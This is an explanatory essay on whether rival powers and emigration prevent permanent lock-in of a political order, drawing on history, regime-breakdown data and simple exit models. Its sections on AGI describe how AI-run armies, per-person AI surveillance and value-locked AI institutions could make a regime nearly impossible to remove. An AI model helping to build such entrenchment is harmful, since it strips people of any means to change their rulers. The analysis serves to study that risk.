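# Multipolarity, Competition and Exit as Safeguards Against Permanent Lock-in

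## What lock-in and multipolarity mean, and the claim to be tested

In writing about humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event that makes one outcome very likely for some important feature of that future that was previously undecided. In its political form, a government, ruling group or ideology gains control of the world and never loses it. Multipolarity is a term from international relations for a world in which several actors are each strong enough that none can dictate to the rest. Some writers claim that multipolarity is the main protection against a permanently entrenched world order, because rivals can defeat, outperform or embarrass a bad regime, and its people can leave. Artificial intelligence has increased interest in this claim because it may disable several of the other things that have brought regimes down.

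### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in as an event that reduces uncertainty about the long-run future. Before the event, there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee the weather or the DNA of future people. Human extinction meets this definition, and so does a case with no ruler, in which independent groups settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

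The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in differently. In *The precipice* (2020), he describes it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". He also writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", among which he counts extinction, a collapse without recovery and a lasting dystopia. His test depends on whether anyone is able to make the change, and Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because somebody must first decide whose abilities count. If a state handed its army and courts to AI systems built to dislike any amendment to its constitution, the constitution would be locked in on the probability definition, because the systems would never amend it, but arguably not by Ord's test, because they could.

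The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), prefers the probability definition for the same reason: in the central cases, the people in power could change course but won't. This matters for the claim about rivals, who are useful because they can act when the rulers do not want to. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that the definition groups a rash decision to freeze one group's current opinions with a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind. It also has no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of judgement. The definition does not imply that lock-in is bad, since people might reasonably want some basic rights to last for a very long time.

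### Singletons, hegemons and poles

The word singleton, in this sense, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) applies it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, or even a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that quietly enforces a few background conditions, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. Like a liberal democracy, a singleton can contain many kinds of people with conflicting aims. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

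A hegemon is one actor that clearly outmatches every other, whether or not it rules them. It becomes a singleton only if it uses its lead to remove all possible challengers. A bipolar world has two powers, neither of which can dictate to the other, as in the Cold War, and a multipolar world has several. Writers on AI apply the same terms to AI systems. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on superintelligence, asks whether one such system or many will shape the future. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems, which game theory can describe, from a world of almost countless AIs, which requires the tools of economics and evolutionary theory. The two lie on a continuum, and the term "multipolar" covers much of it.

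The number of powers is a weak guide to whether anyone can change things. An arrangement is contestable when someone has a realistic chance of displacing or altering it. A world republic with honest elections would be a singleton, but it would be contestable because voters could remove its government. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions of this kind, which are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Conversely, a world of ten states would be multipolar but not contestable if each state had a perfect defence and a ruler whom no one inside could remove. Anyone who recommends plurality as a safeguard therefore needs to explain how it produces contestability.

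### The hazard rate

How firmly an order stands is a matter of degree, captured mostly by its hazard rate, the chance per year that something overturns it if it is still standing. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 5 percent a year, an order has about a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century and an even chance of falling within 14 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and reaches an even chance of falling only after nearly 700 years.

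Even the second order is far from permanent, with about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order would need a hazard rate that stays below about 0.7 in a million per year. A safeguard against lock-in is whatever keeps the rate from falling near zero. It can be weak in any given decade and still rule out permanence, as long as it never fades. But a weak safeguard can still allow a lot of harm, since an order that lasts 700 years can harm dozens of generations before it falls.

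The rate need not be constant, and rulers can lower it. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to become secure for forty. As an invented example, suppose the risk of falling is 10 percent in the first decade, 5 percent over the next twenty years, 2.5 percent over the following forty, and keeps halving as each period doubles. The risks then shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, and the chance of never falling is about 81 percent, even though no single step looks like a bid for permanent power.

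Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a chance of 0.1 percent a year, it has about a 63 percent chance of entering one within a thousand years. A plural world therefore has to stay plural every year, because a would-be permanent ruler needs to succeed only once. The argument assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but a world that took precautions might lower it.

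### Why AGI might push the rate towards zero

The total risk to a regime is roughly the sum of separate risks: the death of its leader, a coup, a popular revolt, a slow drift away from its founding aims, a natural disaster, and a foreign rival. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these risks. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

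Institutions can drift from their founders' goals, partly because written founding documents leave later readers guessing about cases the founders never imagined. With AGI, an institution could instead store a mind that understands its goals, and consult it. Digital storage can be made very reliable by comparing copies to correct errors. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001 percent. Keeping copies on several continents would protect the data from any local disaster. A harder problem is that a working AI system has to learn, and learning might shift its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution regularly reset its systems to a tested state and ask a fresh copy of the original to judge doubtful cases. MacAskill likens this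 to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

A coup needs soldiers or police who take part or stand aside. A regime whose army, police and administration consist of AI systems loyal to its goals has no such people. Revolt from below also becomes hard, since the regime could assign an AI observer to every person. The three authors estimated that renting computing power on the scale of a human brain cost around $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall a long way.

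Finally, software does not age, so nobody has to hand over power to an heir. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also report, found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and the case for a near-zero hazard depends much more on machines being loyal than on rulers being immortal.

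The paper claims only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. It expresses confidence about storing goals and suppressing disruption, but less about making AI systems that reliably hold the intended goals and keep holding them, which is still an unsolved problem. The last step of its argument applies only to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Without that dominance, a foreign rival could still disrupt the institution.

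Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He reviews what has stopped past rulers from locking their societies in place permanently, and finds that technology could plausibly eliminate ageing, generational turnover, natural shocks and the difficulty of monitoring a population. He thinks competition between societies is the least likely of these obstacles to disappear, because a government with total control at home can still be attacked from outside. This is the best support for calling rivalry the *main* safeguard rather than one of several. He adds that competition might still disappear if one developer of advanced AI gained a lead worth centuries of ordinary progress, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

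### The claim, its defenders and its doubters

Bostrom stated the claim two decades ago. He wrote that if one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, supply it with technology, or serve as a model for its reformers. None of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton. But Bostrom also has doubts about the claim. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he saw reasons to welcome a good one, which could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space, and steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants.

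Recent defenders of multipolarity mostly write about AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for keeping power spread among many actors, but worries that compounding growth could let one of them outgrow the rest. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on the design of one system, with a "Plural" one, whose safety comes from broad access to many systems. He puts the burden of proof on the singleton's advocates, because more than a century of history shows the danger of concentrated power, while the evidence for runaway AI so far is mostly thought experiments. That history is weaker evidence than he suggests, because every tyranny in it existed alongside other states, and there has never been a singleton to compare them with. A reader commenting on the essay objects that nobody would praise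 a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post setting out the interests of the Foresight Institute, a funder of technology research, makes a more modest case. It lists the dangers on each side and concludes that multipolar futures deserve more study. Millidge is more torn, because having many AIs would give developers several attempts at building one that shares human values and make it less important to come first, but competition among the AIs might also erode those values. MacAskill accepts part of the claim. He counts rivalry among the historical drivers of change and expects a concentration of power to weaken it, but he doubts that plurality will survive explosive AI progress and thinks that a plural world can itself become locked in.

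Breaking the claim into five premises makes these disagreements easier to follow. If true, the first four would make plurality a good safeguard, and the fifth would make it the main one.

1. Rivalry and exit have overturned entrenched orders. It is not enough that regimes fell while rivals existed; the rivals, or the departures, must have made the fall more likely or brought it sooner.

2. Plurality can last once AI is advanced. This fails if the first developer's lead grows until no one else can resist, or if the leading powers merge or collude.

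3. The costs of plurality are bearable. Rival powers fight wars and race one another to build dangerous technology, and a safeguard that brought on a catastrophe would be a poor bargain.

4. Plurality does not itself fix the future. Competition may reward whoever expands fastest until only one way of life remains, and evenly matched powers may hold their borders and their internal regimes in place for good.

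5. Nothing else protects as well. The alternatives include constitutional limits on a single world authority, and Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton might deliberately keep an internal ecology of different societies.

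## How outside rivals have ended entrenched regimes

The first premise is that outside rivals helped cause the fall of entrenched regimes. An outside power can conquer the regime, or frighten its rulers into copying foreign methods that may undo the order they meant to protect. If the outside power's people live better, the regime's own subjects and officials may also stop believing in it. Neighbours also take in emigrants, and the threat of emigration restrains the regime.

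### Conquest, imitation and example

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a regime ended by conquest. Germans who opposed Hitler never removed him. Army officers made the best-known attempt in July 1944 and failed. Ten months later, Allied armies had occupied the country. Historians disagree about how long the regime would have lasted without the conquest. Hans Mommsen argued that it was destroying itself through ever more radical policies and the decay of orderly government. Tim Mason thought economic strain at home had pushed Hitler into war in 1939, which Richard Overy disputed. Even if Mommsen was right, the regime destroyed itself by starting a war, and it lost that war because other states were strong enough to defeat it.

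Conquest replaces a regime with one the conqueror prefers. Soviet forces inflicted most of Germany's military losses, and Stalin then installed communist governments across eastern Europe that lasted until 1989.

In Japan, foreign pressure helped bring down the old order without an occupation. The Tokugawa shoguns, or military governors, had ruled since the early seventeenth century and had kept out nearly all foreigners. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships and demanded a treaty. The shogunate knew that British gunboats had helped defeat China a decade earlier, and it signed in 1854. In 1858 it accepted trade treaties that fixed Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū came under fire from Western warships in 1863 and 1864, bought Western weapons, and led the overthrow of the shogun in 1868. Within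 a decade the new government had abolished the domains, introduced conscription and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends.

Historians have long disputed how much of this Perry caused. In 1940, E. H. Norman stressed internal decay, citing indebted lords, rising merchants, and discontented lower samurai. W. G. Beasley, in *The Meiji Restoration* (1972), gave more weight to the nationalism that the foreign threat provoked. The two accounts are compatible if the warships turned a slow decline into a crisis, but in that case foreign pressure explains when the regime fell better than it explains why the regime fell at all.

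The late Soviet Union is the case usually cited for the power of a rival's example. Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, wrote in his memoirs that visits to western Europe in the 1970s left him asking why Soviet living standards were lower. Alexander Yakovlev, who shaped Gorbachev's policy of openness, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Stephen Kotkin, in *Armageddon Averted* (2001), treats the prosperity of the post-war capitalist countries as a standard that Soviet socialism could not meet. Archie Brown puts more weight on Gorbachev himself, arguing that nobody else in the leadership of 1985 would have attempted such reforms. Serhii Plokhy puts more weight on the national republics, above all Ukraine. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review essay on dictatorships, lists economic decay, the elite's misjudgement of what reform would do, and the loss of international support as causes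 of the collapse. Western example figures in most of these accounts, but in none of them could it have ended the regime without a leadership willing to act on it.

Other communist governments faced the same example and survived. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that of the 16 communist countries of 1988, five soon ceased to exist and one fell to warlords. Five of the remaining ten became democracies, and the other five, including China, kept their old regimes. China's leaders had already begun copying the market economies around them, which changed the lives of most Chinese people and probably helped the Communist Party to keep control. Imitation under pressure can therefore prolong a regime as well as end it. Whether such imitation counts against lock-in depends on which feature of the society is supposed to be locked in.

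### The argument from a divided Europe

David Hume argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that learning does best among neighbouring independent states that trade with one another. He thought that small territories limit the power of rulers, and that rivalry between nations stops thinkers from deferring to a single authority. He contrasted these states with China, where a shared language and law helped the teaching of Confucius spread everywhere and nobody dared to resist it.

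In the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon argued that a tyrant in modern Europe would be restrained by the example of his equals, the fear of censure, the advice of his allies and the threat of his enemies, and that his victims could escape abroad. Rome's subjects had nowhere to go, so the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. The empire eventually fell, partly to peoples from outside it.

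Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred separate states, even mutually suspicious ones, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy becomes a soulless despotism and finally collapses into anarchy. Unlike people who worry about lock-in today, he expected a world despotism to fail. His prediction depends on governments being weak over long distances, which AI might change.

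Two recent books give the theory its modern form. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel asks why no later power rebuilt Rome's dominance of Europe while China's empire kept re-forming. Part of his answer is that Europe lay far from the steppe, whose mounted armies repeatedly drove the formation of large empires. He also points out that medieval rulers had to bargain with lords, towns and the Church. He argues that this lasting failure of empire opened the way to modern growth. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr explains how political division could protect unorthodox thinkers. Rulers and churches tried to suppress them but could not coordinate, so a writer in trouble in one state could move to another or publish there. He adds that division would have achieved little without a shared scholarly culture, the "Republic of Letters", which gave each thinker readers and critics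 across the continent.

One objection is that many regions with competing states had no industrial revolution, including India after the decline of the Mughal empire and much of Southeast Asia. Mokyr can reply that these places lacked the common market in ideas, and Scheidel that division was necessary but not sufficient. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, since there was only one first industrial revolution. Competition can also end with one state conquering the rest, as Qin did in 221 BC to the other Warring States of China, which had been inventive rivals until then.

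Europe's rivalry was also very violent. Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), calculated that at least one great power was at war in 95 percent of the years of the sixteenth century, 94 percent of the seventeenth and 78 percent of the eighteenth. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. The same competition helped drive European states overseas, where they imposed rulers whom the inhabitants often could not remove for generations.

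These writers mostly explain why Europe became inventive and, in places, free. That is weaker than showing that rivals overturn entrenched rulers, and several European dynasties held their thrones for centuries despite this competition.

### Caplan on succession

Bryan Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. In highlights he posted on Econlib in 2005, he noted that only Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan concludes that succession is the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts.

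Foreign rivals make succession much harder for a totalitarian state. To last, the state must choose new leaders who still believe in it. But if it has freer rivals, it must also let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their faith. A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger, alongside any technology that solves the succession problem. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admits that the figure involves a lot of guesswork.

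In a comment on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader suggests that successors also soften because a founding dictator eliminates everyone as ruthless as himself, leaving only milder people to inherit power. This would happen even without a foreign rival. The commenter suggests that North Korea escaped the pattern by passing power within a family, though another participant doubts that family succession reliably selects for brutality.

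Ageing matters because it forces successions. Caplan told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that if Stalin had stopped ageing, he would have an 80 percent chance of ruling Russia today. Anders Sandberg disagreed, estimating only four extra years from a statistical model fitted to databases of political leaders, in which authoritarian rulers last roughly 12 years on average. In his account, a dictator's risk of losing power is greatest just after he takes it, falls as he removes his competitors, and slowly rises again later, partly because of ageing.

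If the yearly risk is constant, an average of 12 years implies a risk of about 8.3 percent a year and an average of 16 years about 6.3 percent, so ageing would account for about a quarter of the total. That is more than the four-year difference suggests but far less than Caplan's view of Stalin implies. Part of the gap arises because an average over hundreds of ordinary dictators is weak evidence about the rare one who has already purged every competitor. Long-lived ideologies need rulers like that, so the average is also weak evidence about them.

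### How autocrats and autocracies have ended

Overall, regime insiders have removed more dictators than foreign intervention has. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 who left by unconstitutional means, regime insiders removed 205 (68 percent), popular uprisings 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20, and foreign intervention 16 (about 5 percent).

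Since the Cold War, the causes of autocrats' ouster have shifted from coups toward revolts, both of which are internal. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's figures to 2012, reports that the share of ousted autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent, while the share who fell to coups dropped from as much as half in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10 percent.

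A dictator's fall often leaves his regime standing. Geddes and colleagues followed 280 autocratic regimes in countries of more than a million people from 1946 to 2010, counting a new regime only when the group that supplies the leaders, or the rules for choosing them, changed. The regime outlasted the dictator's fall about half the time. Half of all regimes ended within 14 years, equivalent to a constant hazard rate of just under 5 percent a year. The yearly rate was about 2 percent for monarchies and 13 percent for military regimes. Natural deaths end regimes even less often than ousters do. *When Dictators Die* (2016) reported that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and predicted that their deaths would leave their systems in place. These findings are compatible with Caplan's thesis, since Stalin's regime also outlived him, but they mean that succession has mainly changed how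 regimes behave and only sometimes which group rules.

The post-war record may understate how often conquest ends regimes. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes of every kind, including democracies and colonies, between 1789 and 2016. Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves were the most common endings, but inter-state war and foreign intervention each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. Endings through war came in waves, highest in the Napoleonic era and around the end of the Second World War, with few between general wars. From 1880 to the First World War, for example, only 1 to 5 percent of all regimes broke down in a given year.

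Lists like these also record the immediate cause of a regime's fall and can miss the foreign influence behind it. The overthrow of Japan's shogunate in 1868 would look purely internal without Commodore Perry's expedition in view. In 1848 about a fifth of the world's regimes broke down, several of them within weeks of the revolution in France. Djuve and colleagues attribute some of these breakdowns to popular uprisings, though the French example plainly mattered. The results also depend heavily on how a regime is defined. In Iran, Geddes and colleagues treat the years from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues break the period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the CIA-backed coup of 1953.

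Rival powers can also help regimes survive. Geddes and colleagues link the changing number of party and military dictatorships to American and Soviet support during the Cold War, and they note that dominant-party dictatorships declined by about half when it ended. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* describes how Western governments have since discouraged coups by suspending aid to the countries where they happen. The policy is meant to protect elected governments, but it may also make some autocrats safer from their own officers.

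Outside rivals have directly caused only about one in twenty irregular removals of dictators since 1946, a smaller share than in the great wars before then. Their indirect influence, through imitation and example, is probably larger than their direct influence, but nobody has measured it, and some of it makes removal less likely.

### What AI might leave in place

Advanced AI would affect these causes unequally. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that military-led regimes do not last as long as civilian ones, and one likely reason is that officers have the means to remove a ruler who displeases them. Machines that obeyed the ruler would take those means away, and cheap surveillance would make revolts hard to organise. On Svolik's figures, insiders, uprisings and public pressure together account for 88 percent of the irregular removals. A ruler or ruling system that did not age would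 also avoid forced successions. Good advice might make rulers' blunders rarer, such as Augusto Pinochet's decision as Chile's military ruler to hold the 1988 plebiscite, which he expected to win but lost.

If AI removed every internal cause of regime collapse, foreign intervention would remain. Suppose outsiders kept ending regimes at their post-war rate, roughly 0.25 percent a year (a twentieth of the 5 percent that ended each year from all causes). Half of all regimes would still fall within about 280 years, and only 8 percent would last a thousand. This is the strongest argument for the premise that outside rivals can prevent lock-in, because even a cause that ended few regimes in the past would be enough to prevent permanence.

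But the post-war figure comes largely from strong states attacking weaker ones. Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979, and the United States removed Manuel Noriega in Panama and Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Nobody has conquered a state with nuclear weapons, so the rate may already be far below 0.25 percent for the powers most able to entrench themselves.

Imitation and example could not easily make up the difference either, because both work through insiders. Caplan's dilemma arises because a state that wants to keep up must educate people who may then stop believing in the regime. If AI systems did the research and ran the ministries, rulers could learn from rivals without exposing any possible successor to them. Forethought also raises the possibility of technological maturity, in which no new inventions arrive to upset a settled order. A regime that already had everything worth copying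 would face little pressure to change. Conquest is the only mechanism that does not require insiders to act, so rivals would protect the future from a regime that AI had secured at home only if they were able and willing to attack it.

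## Leaving as a check on power

Unlike conquest, emigration doesn't depend on a foreign state choosing to fight. People need only somewhere to go and a way to get there. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), using "exit" for leaving an organisation or country and "voice" for staying and pressing for change. He mostly treated exit as weakening voice, because the people most likely to complain leave when leaving is easy.

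*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) traces the hope that exit restrains rulers to eighteenth-century writers on movable wealth. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send money abroad without a trace. He thought rulers could no longer seize fortunes at will and so had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that owners of capital, unlike landowners, can move their wealth abroad to avoid a tax. Hirschman was less enthusiastic. He wrote that by his own time, capital often fled from governments that were trying to tax privilege or spread the gains of growth. Exit gives influence to people who can afford to move, and they may oppose a good reform as much as an arbitrary seizure.

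### Choosing among towns

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) models people choosing among governments. A town cannot easily learn how much its residents value parks or police, because each resident gains by understating that value and letting others pay. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family with children moves to a town that spends heavily on schools, and someone indifferent to beaches avoids a town that taxes its residents to pay for lifeguards.

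The model has seven assumptions:

1. People move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town charges and provides.
3. There are many towns.
4. Jobs tie nobody down, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each town has an ideal size, which depends on something fixed, such as the length of its beach.
7. Towns below that size seek newcomers, and towns above it discourage them.

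In Tiebout's model, governments don't have to respond to their residents. Each town keeps its own taxes and services while people choose where to live, so the process could work even against a stubborn ruler. But *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley, 1981) showed that a rigorous version works only under very special assumptions, which make the public goods essentially private. When these were relaxed, a stable arrangement sometimes did not exist or was wasteful. Countries fit the assumptions much worse than suburbs do because they are fewer, differ in language, and can refuse entry. American towns also lie inside a larger state that prevents them from stopping residents who want to leave, and no such authority exists above countries.

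### The most a ruler can take

Suppose a ruler takes a share *t* of each resident's income *y*. Moving costs *c*, and the next-best place takes a share *t0*. A person who stays keeps (1 − *t*)*y*, and one who leaves keeps (1 − *t0*)*y* − *c*, so people stay only while *t* is at most *t0* + *c*/*y*. With *y* = 50, *c* = 5 and *t0* = 0.3, the highest share the ruler can take before people leave is 0.4. At that share, a resident keeps 30 whether they stay or move.

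This calculation compares the cost of moving with one year's income. Someone who expects to benefit for ten years can spread the cost, which lowers the ceiling to 0.31, so young people are harder to exploit than old ones. The ceiling also falls as income rises. Over one year, it is 0.8 for a person earning 10 and 0.325 for a person earning 200.

People who can leave may protect the rest from higher taxes if the ruler has to charge everyone the same rate. Suppose nine residents earn 50 each and one earns 200. At a rate of 0.4, the rich resident leaves and the ruler collects 180. At 0.325, everyone stays and he collects about 211, so he prefers the lower rate. If he can set a different rate for each person, he can charge the rich resident 0.325 and the other nine 0.4, which raises 245 and leaves the nine unprotected.

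Voice can bring the rate below the ceiling. Each resident who stays avoids a moving cost of 5, but a ruler who charges 0.4 takes all of that saving. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats voice as a costly capacity to take part in setting policy. This capacity earns an organisation's members a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. Residents who could bargain might bring the rate down to 0.35 and keep 32.5 each.

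How well the option to leave protects people depends on how well other countries would treat them. If two equal countries agree to take 0.6, residents of either would tolerate 0.7. Each ruler still has a reason to cheat, because cutting his take to just under 0.5 would attract the other country's whole population. He would then collect nearly 50 for each of his original residents instead of 30. He loses that reason if the rulers also agree to turn away each other's emigrants. AI might make such agreements last. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 that AI systems might be able to enforce deals between powers forever, though she was unsure whether this would be technically possible.

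A ruler can also raise *c*, by threatening to imprison or shoot people who try to leave. In the example, once the expected cost reaches 35, the ceiling is 1 and exit no longer limits him. Rulers have most reason to do this when leaving is easy and labour is scarce. Evsey Domar explained Russian serfdom in this way in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), arguing that the state bound peasants to their lords' estates because they could otherwise move to open land.

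When no other place exists, *t0* is undefined and the formula sets no limit. A world ruler would still have to worry about revolt and how much people produce under pressure. People could also try to live beyond the ruler's reach, as members of the Nambikwara bands of Brazil did when a chief became too demanding. Hirschman pointed out that such stateless societies were no match for centralised ones that allowed no exit.

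### East Germany

At least three million people moved from East to West Germany between 1945 and 1961, many of them young and well educated. The East German government then built the Berlin Wall, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year. Hirschman compared this with Ireland, which was losing about 1.5 percent of its population a year in the late 1950s. Irish politicians responded with a plan for economic development. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman thought Britain's weakening economy might explain part of the drop. The threat of exit can therefore lead rulers to govern better or to close the border, depending on which they find easier.

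In 1989 the Berlin Wall stopped keeping East Germans in because Hungary opened a way around it. Hungary began dismantling its border fence with Austria in May and let East Germans cross in September. West Germany recognised them as citizens and they already spoke the language, so moving was unusually easy for them.

Hirschman (1993) argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that mass flight and mass protest together brought down the East German regime. This revised his earlier view, and he credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted it. Some demonstrators in Leipzig demanded to leave. Others answered "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman this meant that they would stay although they disliked the place, and that the government would not get rid of them. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched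 in the city, and the police did not fire. The Wall opened a month later.

Publicity probably explains much of the change. A Protestant bishop whom Hirschman quoted complained that the emigrants of 1984 had slipped away in silence. In 1989 East Germans could watch on West German television as crowds left, and see how many others were unhappy. The departures also made it hard for reformers to believe that patience would be enough.

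The East German case is good evidence that exit can set off voice, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, whereas Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953. Few discontented populations have a rich neighbour that shares their language and grants them citizenship on arrival.

### When emigration steadies the ruler

Hirschman also described emigration as a safety valve. The emigrants who left Europe by ship in the nineteenth century included many actual or potential socialists and revolutionaries, and he cited a study of Italy that linked higher emigration to a smaller socialist vote. He suggested that their departure may have made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who remained. A ruler can also use emigration this way without making any reforms. Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans leave through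 the port of Mariel in 1980, and his government stayed in power.

East German officials tried to choose who left. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, coded more than 20,000 pages of applications from the state archives. Officials were more likely to let active opponents leave, but also more likely to punish them for applying. They were also more likely to approve pensioners and less likely to approve professionals. The punishment deterred people from posing as dissidents to get a visa, and the state kept the workers it needed.

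East Germany's 1983 emigration reform eventually backfired. The government adopted it partly in return for West German loans, and an additional 65,200 people left over the next two years. In *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, Lueders (2025) compared counties that lost many people in 1984 with counties that lost few, before and after the wave of emigration. In the year after it, border crimes in the high-emigration counties fell by about 15 percent and other political crimes by about 13 percent. From 1987 border crimes, mostly attempts to cross illegally, rose sharply, and over the whole later period they were more than 200 percent higher than the comparison would predict. Petitions about exit visas also rose. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 percent, but that result disappeared when Lueders measured crime per head, so it may reflect only a smaller population.

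Studies of many countries find that the political effect of emigration depends on where people go. Using half a century of migration data, Miller and Peters (2018), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, found that autocracies were more likely to become democracies when their emigrants went disproportionately to democratic countries. Larger expected economic emigration, by contrast, predicted that the autocrat would stay in power. They estimated expected emigration from geography and economic conditions, which reduces the risk that the results reflect failing regimes driving people out. In *Emigration and Political Contestation*, Peters and Miller found that emigration reduced strikes, protests and political violence between 1960 and 2010, though larger flows to democracies could increase peaceful protest in autocracies.

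Emigration can also weaken democracies. Auer and Schaub (2024), in *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy*, argue that emigrants from central and eastern Europe tend to be more liberal than those who stay, so large departures weaken liberal politics at home. A seminar paper, *Exit and Voice: Germany, 1848–1933*, finds a similar pattern over a longer period. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848, and places with more emigration in those years gave the Nazi Party a larger share of the vote some eight decades later. The association is modest, with each standard deviation of emigration corresponding to 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations of the vote, and many other events in the intervening decades could have affected the result.

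Emigration can raise or lower a government's chance of falling in a given year. It can help topple a government when departures are visible and emigrants in freer countries stay in touch with people at home, but it can also remove the people who would have led a revolt. Venezuela lost more than seven million people, roughly a quarter of its population, in the decade after 2014, and Nicolás Maduro was still president at the end of it.

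### Whether the ruler needs anyone

The exit ceiling tacitly assumes that the ruler loses something when people leave. Suppose he spends 12 a year on schools, clinics and pensions for each resident. At a rate of 0.4 on an income of 50, he collects 20 from each, so every departure costs him 8. If AI does most of the work and a resident's income falls to 10, he collects only 4, so each departure saves him 8 and he may be glad to see people go.

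If AI made immigrants' work unnecessary, other governments would have less reason to admit people who want to leave their own country. Those people might then have nowhere to go, even if no ruler stopped them from leaving. AI could also make a country so rich that taking in newcomers costs it very little. But refugees would then depend on that country's generosity, whereas today they can also offer it their work.

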